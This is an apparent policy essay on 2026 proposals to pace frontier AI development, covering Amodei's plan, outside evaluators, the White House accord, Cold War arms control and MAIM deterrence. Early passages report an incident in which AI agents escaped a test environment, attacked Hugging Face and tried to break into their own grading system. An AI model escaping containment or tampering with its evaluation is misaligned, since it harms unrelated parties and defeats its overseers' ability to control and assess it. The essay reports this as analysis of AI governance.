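In January 2026 Amodei argued against a slowdown in *The Adolescence of Technology*, saying that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. By early June Anthropic was calling on the industry to slow or suspend development. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models. Late that month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that developers might have to slow their advances voluntarily to let society catch up. Around the same time more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the American government to help pace the automation of AI development.

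Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Coxon's public warning. He gives two reasons for changing course. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to help build their successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computing and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that similar but milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

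Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have done so. He does not mean a halt to training. He thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI might go wrong. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he believes even an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger.

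His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government help, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
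3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with proper attention to how each side would verify compliance.

Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that the heads of some of the world's largest AI companies joined a call for a slowdown in AI development. They included Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that both men responded favourably, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He points out that when Anthropic's chief executive proposed that everybody slow down, the company was ahead of OpenAI commercially and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

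That makes the proposal harder for a trailing company to accept, since a limit on everyone's progress might preserve Anthropic's lead, much as China might see a freeze on frontier AI as preserving America's. It does not show that the proposal is wrong, and Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes the danger worse. Musk and Altman expressed public approval, but neither had to give up a model or a release date to do so.

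### What the companies did next

The first collective response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which President Trump called "morally binding". According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), it recommends that companies have strong internal controls, make a dedicated team responsible for them, appoint an outside auditor to check them, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the work. Several signatories were already doing some of this.

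The accord covers much of Amodei's first step but does not limit the rate of progress. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". On the day of the signing, OpenAI introduced products meant to make its AI more capable and independent.

Anthropic carried out its own commitment two weeks later. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun working with employee-like access. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives the main terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR publishes its findings,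 and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few pre-agreed categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified.

Such access directly addresses the problem of visibility. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but Amodei admits in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, treats that sentence as the essay's most important admission, because a long report can still be incomplete. Evaluators who can read internal messages and talk to staff are much better placed to notice what a company has left out.

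They have less power than the bank supervisors to whom Amodei compares them, whose authority comes from the law. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away, has too few staff, and is too close to the people it would be checking. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, which give METR more freedom to publish than a sceptic might have expected. The terms don't answer the objection about authority, because METR still cannot stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model, even one it has publicly called dangerous.

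OpenAI announced its own arrangement in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with four organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire), each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The sequence fits a race to the top very well, since Anthropic acted and its closest rival followed a month later. But both companies had signed an accord that called for outside evaluators, and OpenAI had particular reason to reassure people after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic made its commitment 17 days before the accord, so imitation may also have worked indirectly, with the White House taking the idea from Amodei and then asking everyone to adopt it. The behaviour of Google, Meta and xAI could help separate these explanations. If the accord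 is the main cause, all three should bring in outside evaluators on roughly the same schedule. If competition for staff matters more, the companies that lose the most recruits to Anthropic should move first, and OpenAI should come under pressure to give up its right to request delays.

### Is competing on safety enough?

Amodei presents pacing as a way to encourage the race to the top, but only the first of his three steps, inviting evaluators in, fits that description. A company can take that step alone and hope that others copy it, but it can't expect them to copy a slowdown, because a rival that keeps going gains an advantage. He writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that an uncoordinated one would sacrifice it. Anthropic committed on its own only to the first step, which need not slow it down.

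Amodei had already conceded much of this before September. In the January essay, he expected commercial competition to make it increasingly hard to focus on the danger of AI systems acting on their own, and he saw legislation as the only solution. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that he wanted the government to be able to stop dangerous systems. The November essay proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he no longer expects one careful company's example to set a safe speed for the others.

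Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 after running the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defended the strategy in a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company, as the interview's introduction acknowledges. He denies that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks too many of them don't believe in the risks, or don't mind them, and would want to race even if everyone else agreed to stop. He argues that if Anthropic withdrew, its rivals would be delighted and would hire more of the people who want to win. He expects that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries left the industry.

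He argues that a careful company can still do some good among such rivals by developing safety measures so cheap that even an indifferent company will adopt them. It can also try out policies that regulators might later make compulsory, and tell the world what advanced models can do. His model is the campaign for cage-free eggs. Activists found that changing the law was slow, but that a company would often promise to change its suppliers after ten protesters turned up. He estimates that companies have kept about half of those promises, perhaps more. He says the campaign worked because the changes were cheap, and that people who adopt this strategy have to accept that the situation will improve but still not be good.

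The comparison fails for harms that a single company can enable. A company that keeps its promise about eggs helps some hens whatever other companies do, but if five developers refuse to help someone design a pathogen and a sixth agrees, the five refusals may achieve little. Competition can make the average company safer without making every dangerous company safe enough, and the 17 months before Meta published a framework are a long time in AI. Karnofsky replies that partial adoption still matters because careful companies could use their AI systems to detect and resist dangerous ones elsewhere. This seems plausible for hacking, where defenders can repair software before an attack, but less so for a disease that is already spreading.

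Karnofsky, too, sees no route to a low level of risk without government policy, and says that high confidence in safety would require getting out of the race and making everyone follow the same rules. He disagrees with the critics mostly about what a worried person should do until governments act. On that question, the events of 2026 count somewhat against his picture of rivals who simply want to win. More than 1,000 employees at leading companies asked for help in slowing down, and Altman and Musk at least spoke favourably of it. If they meant it, Karnofsky underestimated how many developers would hold back if others did, and an enforceable agreement would be more useful than he allowed.

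### Can states race to the top?

Some of the mechanism works across borders. A Chinese company can read a published safety technique as easily as an American one, and may adopt it if it is cheap. Foreign buyers can also reward the country whose products they trust more, which Brundage and Werner hope will be the United States. These effects apply to products on sale and to faults that buyers notice.

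Market pressures for safety hardly apply to military systems or secret research. An army does not lose customers to a more careful army, and it usually hides the information needed to compare them. Few weapons researchers can leave for the other side because its testing is better. A state can set an example by publishing its testing methods or keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches, and a rival may follow if the practice serves its own interests. But each state would then be improving safety separately, with little added pressure from competition. If one state slows its most advanced research, a rival that carries on will face no market penalty.

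Amodei wants the United States to seek agreements with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, rather than rely on setting an example. He also says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He thus argues for both a race to the top among companies and keeping the lead in a race between countries. An American company that accepts the second argument will have a reason to resist any slowdown that China has not joined.

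### Preparing for law or replacing it

Voluntary practice can make a law easier to pass. Once several companies have published safety frameworks, legislators know that such frameworks are possible and roughly what they cost, and the companies have less reason to oppose a rule that also binds their competitors. This happened in California, where competition among companies helped show legislators what to require. In September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047, the state enacted SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

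Voluntary practice can also give politicians an excuse to do nothing. The September accord was Washington's response to an alarming series of incidents, and Basu says it formalised self-regulation. Companies have used the prospect of cooperation this way before, as when OpenAI offered the federal government a voluntary partnership while asking for relief from state laws. Anthropic's record is mixed. In 2024 it asked California to cut back the parts of SB 1047 that allowed enforcement before any harm had occurred, and after the state amended the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

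The accord leaves room for future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. The effect of such a law would depend heavily on whether states could add to it. Amodei wants any federal law to set mainly a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. A federal law that copied the accord's single page and barred states from adding to it would make the companies' voluntary minimum the most that any American government could require.

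## Deterrence and arms control between rivals

Amodei's plan for pacing AI ends with governments that distrust each other agreeing on limits and verifying compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with nuclear weapons while each kept thousands of warheads ready to use against the other. Their agreements are the main precedent for people who want to restrain AI without asking the United States to stop treating China as a military rival.

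### Limits between enemies

The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that two enemies who would both suffer in a war share some interests and can act on them without liking each other. Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) quotes the three aims they gave for arms control: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the violence of a war if one happens.

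None of these aims necessarily requires fewer weapons. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same period, questions whether arms control always reduces the level of armament. For example, two countries that moved their missiles to submarines, where a surprise attack could not easily destroy them, might both be safer even if they had more missiles in total. Schelling and Halperin also thought restraint could begin without a treaty, with one side holding back and waiting to see whether the other did the same.

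*Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) argues that arms control and military strategy should have substantially the same aims, so a general could support both. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once. Some supporters want disarmament, others a more stable balance, and others an advantage over the rival.

### What the superpowers limited in 1972

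After two and a half years of talks, President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, known together as SALT I. One, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, allowed each country only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles. A country that could stop most missiles might think it could strike first and survive the retaliation. Its rival would then want more missiles to overwhelm the defence.

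The other agreement, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the numbers:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine launch tubes allowed | 710 | 950 |
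| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

A country could exceed its starting number of submarine tubes only by dismantling older launchers. The Soviet Union therefore kept about 2,360 launchers, compared with 1,710 for the United States.

Under SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's launchers by satellite, without having to admit inspectors. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I Text* includes their promises not to interfere with this monitoring or deliberately hide anything from it. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, dealt with how the agreements were working. The negotiators also put numbers on vague words such as "significantly". Neither side could "significantly" enlarge its silos, which they agreed meant by more than 10 to 15 percent, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*.

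The agreement did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry. The United States and the Soviet Union had planned to start talks in the autumn of 1968 but began a year later. *SALT Treaties* recounts that during the delay the United States successfully tested missiles whose warheads could each hit a different target, five years before the Soviet Union did. The negotiators did not restrict these missiles, and the number of warheads kept growing.

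Putting several warheads on each missile can give a country a reason to strike first, even if the number of launchers stays the same. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires everything destroys 500 silos and has nothing left, while its victim still has 500 missiles. If each missile carries three, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333. An essay in Time, *A New Approach to Arms Control*, concluded that multiple warheads had made the SALT approach obsolete, and that a freeze would only prolong a precarious situation.

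### Selling the agreements at home

Nixon's officials had to explain why they had accepted fewer launchers than the Soviet Union. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), briefing notes from the month of the signing, says that the United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers anyway. The Soviet Union was producing eight or nine missile submarines a year, and the United States could not have had its next class of submarine before 1978 even at maximum effort. The freeze thus restricted a growing Soviet programme while requiring the United States to give up very little. Nixon's long record as an anti-communist probably helped too, an effect that political scientists have since tested in experiments.

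This argument rested on advantage, and it soon failed to satisfy people who hoped for disarmament, because they could see that the arsenals were still growing. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* (2009), nobody was seriously thinking of reductions, and the American goal was to slow and eventually halt the increase. William Perry, a senior Pentagon official, later testified in favour of a second agreement, SALT II. *Reflections The SALT Process* quotes him as saying that SALT I had succeeded in "getting the process started" and in limiting missile defences, but essentially not in reducing offensive weapons.

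Hawks objected that the Soviet Union had gained more than the United States. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Moscow kept deploying more capable forces and circumvented or violated its agreements. The complaint about deployments is weak, because the Interim Agreement expressly allowed both sides to modernise and the United States was ahead in multiple-warhead missiles. The charge of cheating is more serious. Arms Control Wonk (2013) says hawks in the Reagan administration compiled a long list of alleged Soviet violations, "some true, mostly over the top", to block new agreements. They also thought Nixon had given up America's ability to build a national missile defence.

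Even so, much of the restraint survived. The two countries signed SALT II in 1979, and although the Senate never ratified it, both still kept to most of its terms in early 1986. In 1987 they agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. The ABM Treaty remained in force after the Soviet Union dissolved, until the United States withdrew in June 2002 to build missile defences. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, as McNamara (2024) notes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

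Rivals can evidently keep arms limits through decades of hostility, several changes of government and repeated accusations of cheating, but only while both think the limits serve them. In 2002 the United States was strong enough to decide that it no longer needed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it withdrew.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a version of deterrence for AI called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, a former Google executive, led the national commission on AI; and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data.

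According to the deterrence argument, a country that alone had superintelligence might be able to dominate every other, or might lose control of it and endanger them all. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a country that expects this has good reason not to try. The sabotage could begin with covert interference in training and escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres or power supplies, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

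Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM both as a prediction of what states will do and as a policy. Under the policy, rivals would discuss in advance which AI projects would provoke an attack and agree on ways to inspect them. Each country would also avoid protecting its projects so heavily that its rival could no longer stop them. The ABM Treaty similarly preserved stability by keeping both sides vulnerable, but MAIM would be considerably better in one respect, because the vulnerable targets would be computers rather than cities.

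Several critics doubt that one country could get far enough ahead to make such attacks worthwhile. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that China has been only months behind the United States and could probably steal an American model if it fell further back. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give anyone absolute dominance.

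Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that self-improving AI could still turn a lead of months into a decisive one, and that governments cannot base their security on hoping it won't. This is a fair point about what governments may fear, and it also means that MAIM works only if leaders believe they are in something close to a race with a finish line, a view that many critics of the arms race framing reject.

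### Could each side see and stop the other?

Deterrence requires each country to know roughly how far its rival's AI has progressed. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is possible because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to hide easily, and because security at most companies is lax enough for foreign spies to get in. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than they suggest. A satellite can find a data centre but can't show what the models trained there are learning. Developers often fail to predict what a new model will be able to do, and can make a finished model much more capable by giving it better tools.

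David Abecassis makes this last point in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt frontier AI development. He also argues that the plan is circular, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of attack to persuade a rival to accept inspections, but a country needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Spying could supply enough information to begin with, though probably not enough to justify bombing a data centre.

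The threat also has to be credible, which means a country must be able and willing to carry it out. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably destroyed only 11 percent of the centrifuges it might have reached. A company whose training run is sabotaged can go back to an earlier saved version. In the war games Abecassis has watched, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both sides' AI projects but never stopped them. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

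How likely must sabotage be before it deters anyone? In the earlier worked example, a government got 4 if both sides held back. Let W be the value of winning and S the value of being left with a sabotaged project. A government does no better by racing than by holding back once the chance of successful sabotage reaches (W − 4)/(W − S). Again, the values are illustrative:

| Value of winning (W) | Value after sabotage (S) | Chance of sabotage needed |
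|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 100% |
| 5 | 1 | 25% |
| 20 | 1 | 84% |
| 20 | −20 | 40% |

The top row illustrates an objection that RAND's Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raise in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). If sabotage only ends the project, the country is no worse off than if it had never started, so it may as well try. The two bottom rows show the difficulty that worries Abecassis. When a country thinks winning means permanent security, only near-certain sabotage will deter it, unless the rival also threatens something much worse, such as a wider war.

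Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country in this position would also have to pay for defences against sabotage, which would divert money from research. Heavy defences would reveal the country's intentions and let its rivals prepare a stronger response. They don't think MAIM must stop every project to be useful, since it could still push a determined country towards slower and less dangerous methods. Their argument is reasonable, but it means MAIM would do more to delay superintelligence than to prevent it.

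### Red lines and escalation

A nuclear attack is easy to recognise, but progress in AI is gradual, so a country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as a red line, and expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence. Abecassis thinks it might do so too quickly for anyone to respond. It is also unclear when the line would be crossed, since AI systems already help to build their successors and the shift to full autonomy may be gradual.

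Hendrycks and Khoja argue that red lines can be vague and still deter. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly what would qualify, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. The example also counts against MAIM, because if vague threats deter cyberattacks, they should deter sabotage of AI as well. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American policy, set out in a 2018 review of nuclear strategy, as a reason for China to fear that sabotaging a data centre would start a nuclear war.

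Proponents of MAIM suggest that a country escalate slowly, beginning with minor sabotage to show its rival that it is serious and leave time to negotiate. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr expect instead that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that a misreading could easily start a war. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, because it depends on both sides being ready to strike first, whereas peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain from doing so.

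Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is a form of preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But China, unlike Iran, can destroy American cities in return. They also say that building superintelligence creates the danger of war, with or without MAIM. That is partly true, but they want governments to become more accepting of attacks on AI projects. This acceptance might help the threat restrain a reckless rival, but it would also make it easier for a frightened rival to attack by mistake.

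Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates the odds of the prediction. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that a plan can be unlikely to work even when each step is probable.

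RAND researchers have offered two alternatives. Mazarr would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each hides, disperses and defends its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience, and say explicitly that their strategy does not restrict the pace of AI. A country that can survive its rival's progress has less reason to panic, much as a safeguard raised the 0 in the worked example. Protecting AI from attack could make war less likely, but hidden and dispersed computers are harder for a rival to count, which could make an arms-control-style limit harder to verify.

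### What could inspectors count?

The 1972 agreements worked because missile silos were large, stayed in one place and had a single use. The most promising things to count in AI have some of these properties.

| What to check | How a rival could check it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory and sales records, devices that report a chip's location | Smuggled chips, and methods that get more from each chip |
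| Data centres | Satellites, power use, visits | What the computers are doing |
| Training runs | Records of computing use, inspections | Runs split between sites, and improvements made after training |
| Uses | Access to staff and activity records | Changes made after the inspectors leave |

The lower rows of the table are closer to the danger but harder to check. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line against a use of AI that a foreign government would find very hard to distinguish from ordinary programming. Abecassis would therefore put red lines much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Governments could watch these more easily and would have more time to respond. He admits that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

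Several authors whom Hatz reviews compare chips to the enriched uranium or plutonium in a bomb, because both are scarce physical inputs that only a few suppliers can make. But a bomb always needs some minimum amount of material, while the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI keeps falling. Suppose two countries freeze the number of chips they have, and better methods halve the computing needed for the same result every year. After three years, the same chips can do what would have taken eight times as many at the start. This is like adding warheads to a fixed number of missiles. Negotiators would have to lower the limit on chips regularly, or limit the size of training runs as well.

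Unlike a missile silo, a data centre that trains a frontier model may also serve hospitals and banks, and it usually belongs to a private company with trade secrets. Inspectors checking for compliance might learn how a rival's best model works. Hatz describes a study of American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with Moscow and Beijing, which found that sharing the more complex technology required a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Software that reported only whether a site complied could reduce the risk of exposure if both countries trusted it.

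Some lessons of the 1972 SALT agreements still apply. The United States and China could agree not to hide large data centres from satellites, and could define a "large" training run in numbers, as the SALT negotiators did with silos. Size is a poor measure of a training run's danger, but the number of launchers was also a poor measure of danger, and limiting it still let each side verify the other's compliance.

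### Does this framing slow AI down?

Deterrence and arms control suit limits better than slowdowns. With a limit, each side knows what to look for, but no inspector can measure how fast a country might have gone without a slowdown. In 1972, American negotiators wanted to slow the growth of Soviet forces, but they asked for a maximum number of launchers.

Some writers think MAIM would slow AI anyway. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) do not count MAIM as racing, because each side would hold the other back. They warn that if AI projects became resistant to other forms of sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile strikes and become dangerously unstable. Delaney thinks China would have to restrain its own AI while sabotaging America's, since otherwise the United States would probably escalate. In his best case, the two countries negotiate a long joint slowdown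 and have to develop ways to verify it. The threat of sabotage would then give them a reason to negotiate, and most of the slowdown would come from the agreement.

A ceiling on chips is the closest thing to a slowdown that both sides could verify, but they would have to agree on where to set it. If each country froze its chips at present levels, China would remain behind. If both accepted a ceiling at today's American level, China could keep building until it caught up, and hawks in Washington would object. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles in 1972, the Soviets had more launchers and the Americans had better warheads, so each government could claim that it had protected something important. It is harder to see how an AI agreement could let both governments claim the same, unless Washington offered access to chips or China secured a higher ceiling on something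 else, such as power supply.

The framing keeps most of the arms race picture, in which two states compete for national power, but a country no longer needs to win as long as nobody else does. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes this change only partly, since its three-part plan includes competitiveness alongside deterrence and keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* presents MAIM as a way to "maintain strategic advantage". An American official could accept this framing and still oppose a testing rule because the rule might help China.

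The MAIM framing doesn't depend on trust, and its closeness to the arms race picture makes it easy for hawks to adopt. But it is much less reliable during a scare. Under MAIM, a report of a secret Chinese data centre is a reason to consider sabotage. Under SALT I, Washington could take a suspicion about a Soviet silo to the Standing Consultative Commission and keep watching by satellite while the two sides argued. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September could handle similar disputes, but the two countries would first need a limit that one could accuse the other of breaking.

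## Common security and the shared risk of losing control

Common security is the doctrine that neither of two rivals can be safe unless the other feels safe too. It starts from the same vulnerability to attack as deterrence, which keeps a country safe through its power to hurt its rival. Some writers who apply the doctrine to AI treat states as the danger to each other, as its inventors did. Others think the main danger is an AI system that no state controls, which would threaten Americans and Chinese alike.

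### The Palme Commission

In 1980 the Swedish politician Olof Palme brought together 14 public figures, most of them former politicians and diplomats, as the Independent Commission on Disarmament and Security Issues. They included Cyrus Vance, a former American secretary of state, and Georgi Arbatov, who advised Soviet leaders on the United States. In their 1982 report, *Common Security*, they wrote that international security must rest on "a commitment to joint survival rather than a threat of mutual destruction".

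The Palme Commission started from the fact that each superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack. More weapons could not make either safe, because they worsened the security dilemma, and a frightened government is more likely to fire early in a crisis. Each country therefore had a selfish interest in its enemy's sense of security. Washington protected Americans when it accepted a limit that reassured Moscow. Schelling and Halperin had also urged enemies to act on shared interests, but they wanted to make deterrence more stable, while the commission wanted to replace it.

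The Olof Palme International Center's successor report, *Common Security 2022*, reprints the commission's six principles. One is that no country can attain security through military superiority, which would rule out trying to win a military AI race. Another is that governments should avoid "linkages" between arms negotiations and political events. Beijing made such a linkage when it suspended arms control talks over Taiwan.

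Barry Blechman, an American expert who worked for the commission, recalls that US arms control organisations liked the report but that the media and the political establishment mostly did not. The Center concedes that governments have not acted on most of the recommendations.

### Cooperative security

After the Soviet Union dissolved, Ashton Carter and William Perry, both future secretaries of defence, and John Steinbruner developed a related but more practical idea in *A New Concept of Cooperative Security* (1992). They wanted governments to prevent wars by agreeing not to assemble the forces needed for a successful invasion. Countries would limit the size and equipment of their armies, organise them to defend their own territory and let others inspect them.

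The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe already worked much like this. NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed it in 1990. It limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks and 6,800 combat aircraft, among other limits, and allowed inspectors to visit bases and count the weapons.

Common security is a reason for restraint, while cooperative security is a way of organising it. A government can accept the Palme Commission's argument without admitting inspectors, or accept limits and inspections only to save money. For AI, the equivalent of an invasion force might be a stock of chips large enough for one country to develop superintelligence quickly. Cooperative security would mean limiting and inspecting such stocks, and it would work only as long as both countries consented. Russia, for example, suspended the 1990 treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, while its army was occupying parts of Ukraine.

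### Gorbachev and the INF Treaty

The best historical case for common security is the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev, who became its leader in March 1985. As part of his "new thinking" in foreign policy, he told a Communist Party congress in early 1986 that security between the superpowers could only be mutual. He had already stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 without waiting for the United States, which kept testing.

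In December 1987, Gorbachev and President Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each country also stationed inspectors outside a missile plant in the other. To get the treaty, Gorbachev dropped his demands that British and French missiles be counted and that Reagan first restrict his missile defence programme. A leader who measured security by comparing arsenals would probably have refused these terms.

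One explanation for why he accepted them comes from the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that scientists and other experts who worked across the Iron Curtain changed what Soviet leaders thought they could safely agree to. In 1986, for example, American seismologists working with a private environmental group set up instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site, which helped show that Moscow could tolerate foreign monitoring. Arbatov's seat on the Palme Commission gave its ideas another route to Moscow. Evangelista also argues that so few people could have so much influence because the leader of a centralised state, though rarely reached by experts, can act quickly once persuaded.

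The Olof Palme International Center credits the commission with influencing Gorbachev, but relies on the recollection of Hans Dahlgren, a former Palme aide. He says Reagan and Gorbachev came to speak almost exactly as the commission had. His account is some evidence that the commission's ideas spread, but it doesn't show that they caused the policy.

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth give more weight to Soviet decline in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000). The Soviet economy had been slowing since the 1970s while the armed forces consumed a very large share of it. On this view, new ideas appealed to Soviet leaders because the country could no longer afford the old policy. Reagan's admirers credit American pressure. NATO began deploying its own intermediate-range missiles in Western Europe in late 1983, and the 1987 INF Treaty closely resembled an offer that Reagan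 had made in 1981 and Moscow had rejected.

Weakness and pressure don't explain the timing very well. Gorbachev's predecessors faced the same missiles and a similar economy, and they responded in 1983 by walking out of the talks. The missiles were a small part of Soviet military spending, so scrapping them saved little. Moscow probably wanted a way out of the confrontation because of weakness and pressure, but ideas help explain why Gorbachev chose one in which he could accept the larger cuts and still consider his country safer.

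The case is less encouraging for AI than it first appears. China's leaders are not looking for a way out of a contest they can't afford, as Gorbachev was, and the Soviet Union dissolved four years after he signed the treaty. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls mentioning the superpowers' nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, who replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

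### Cooperation between states on AI

In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding look for areas where rival countries can cooperate on AI. They used ChatGPT to help analyse 714 policy documents published between 2016 and March 2024 by the United Nations, the World Trade Organization (WTO), the OECD and NATO. They recommend starting with agriculture, education, healthcare, environmental monitoring and cybersecurity, where they think everyone clearly benefits, and then applying the methods that work there to harder areas.

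NATO and the OECD produced 508 of the documents, or 71 percent, and China belongs to neither. Much of the agreement that Turobov and colleagues find is therefore among the United States and its partners. Even a successful project on crop monitoring would not slow frontier AI, except perhaps by giving officials practice at working together. Cybersecurity comes closest to the Palme Commission's reasoning. As powerful models spread to personal devices, criminals in one country can use them to attack any other country, so each government gains if its rival's networks and companies are secure.

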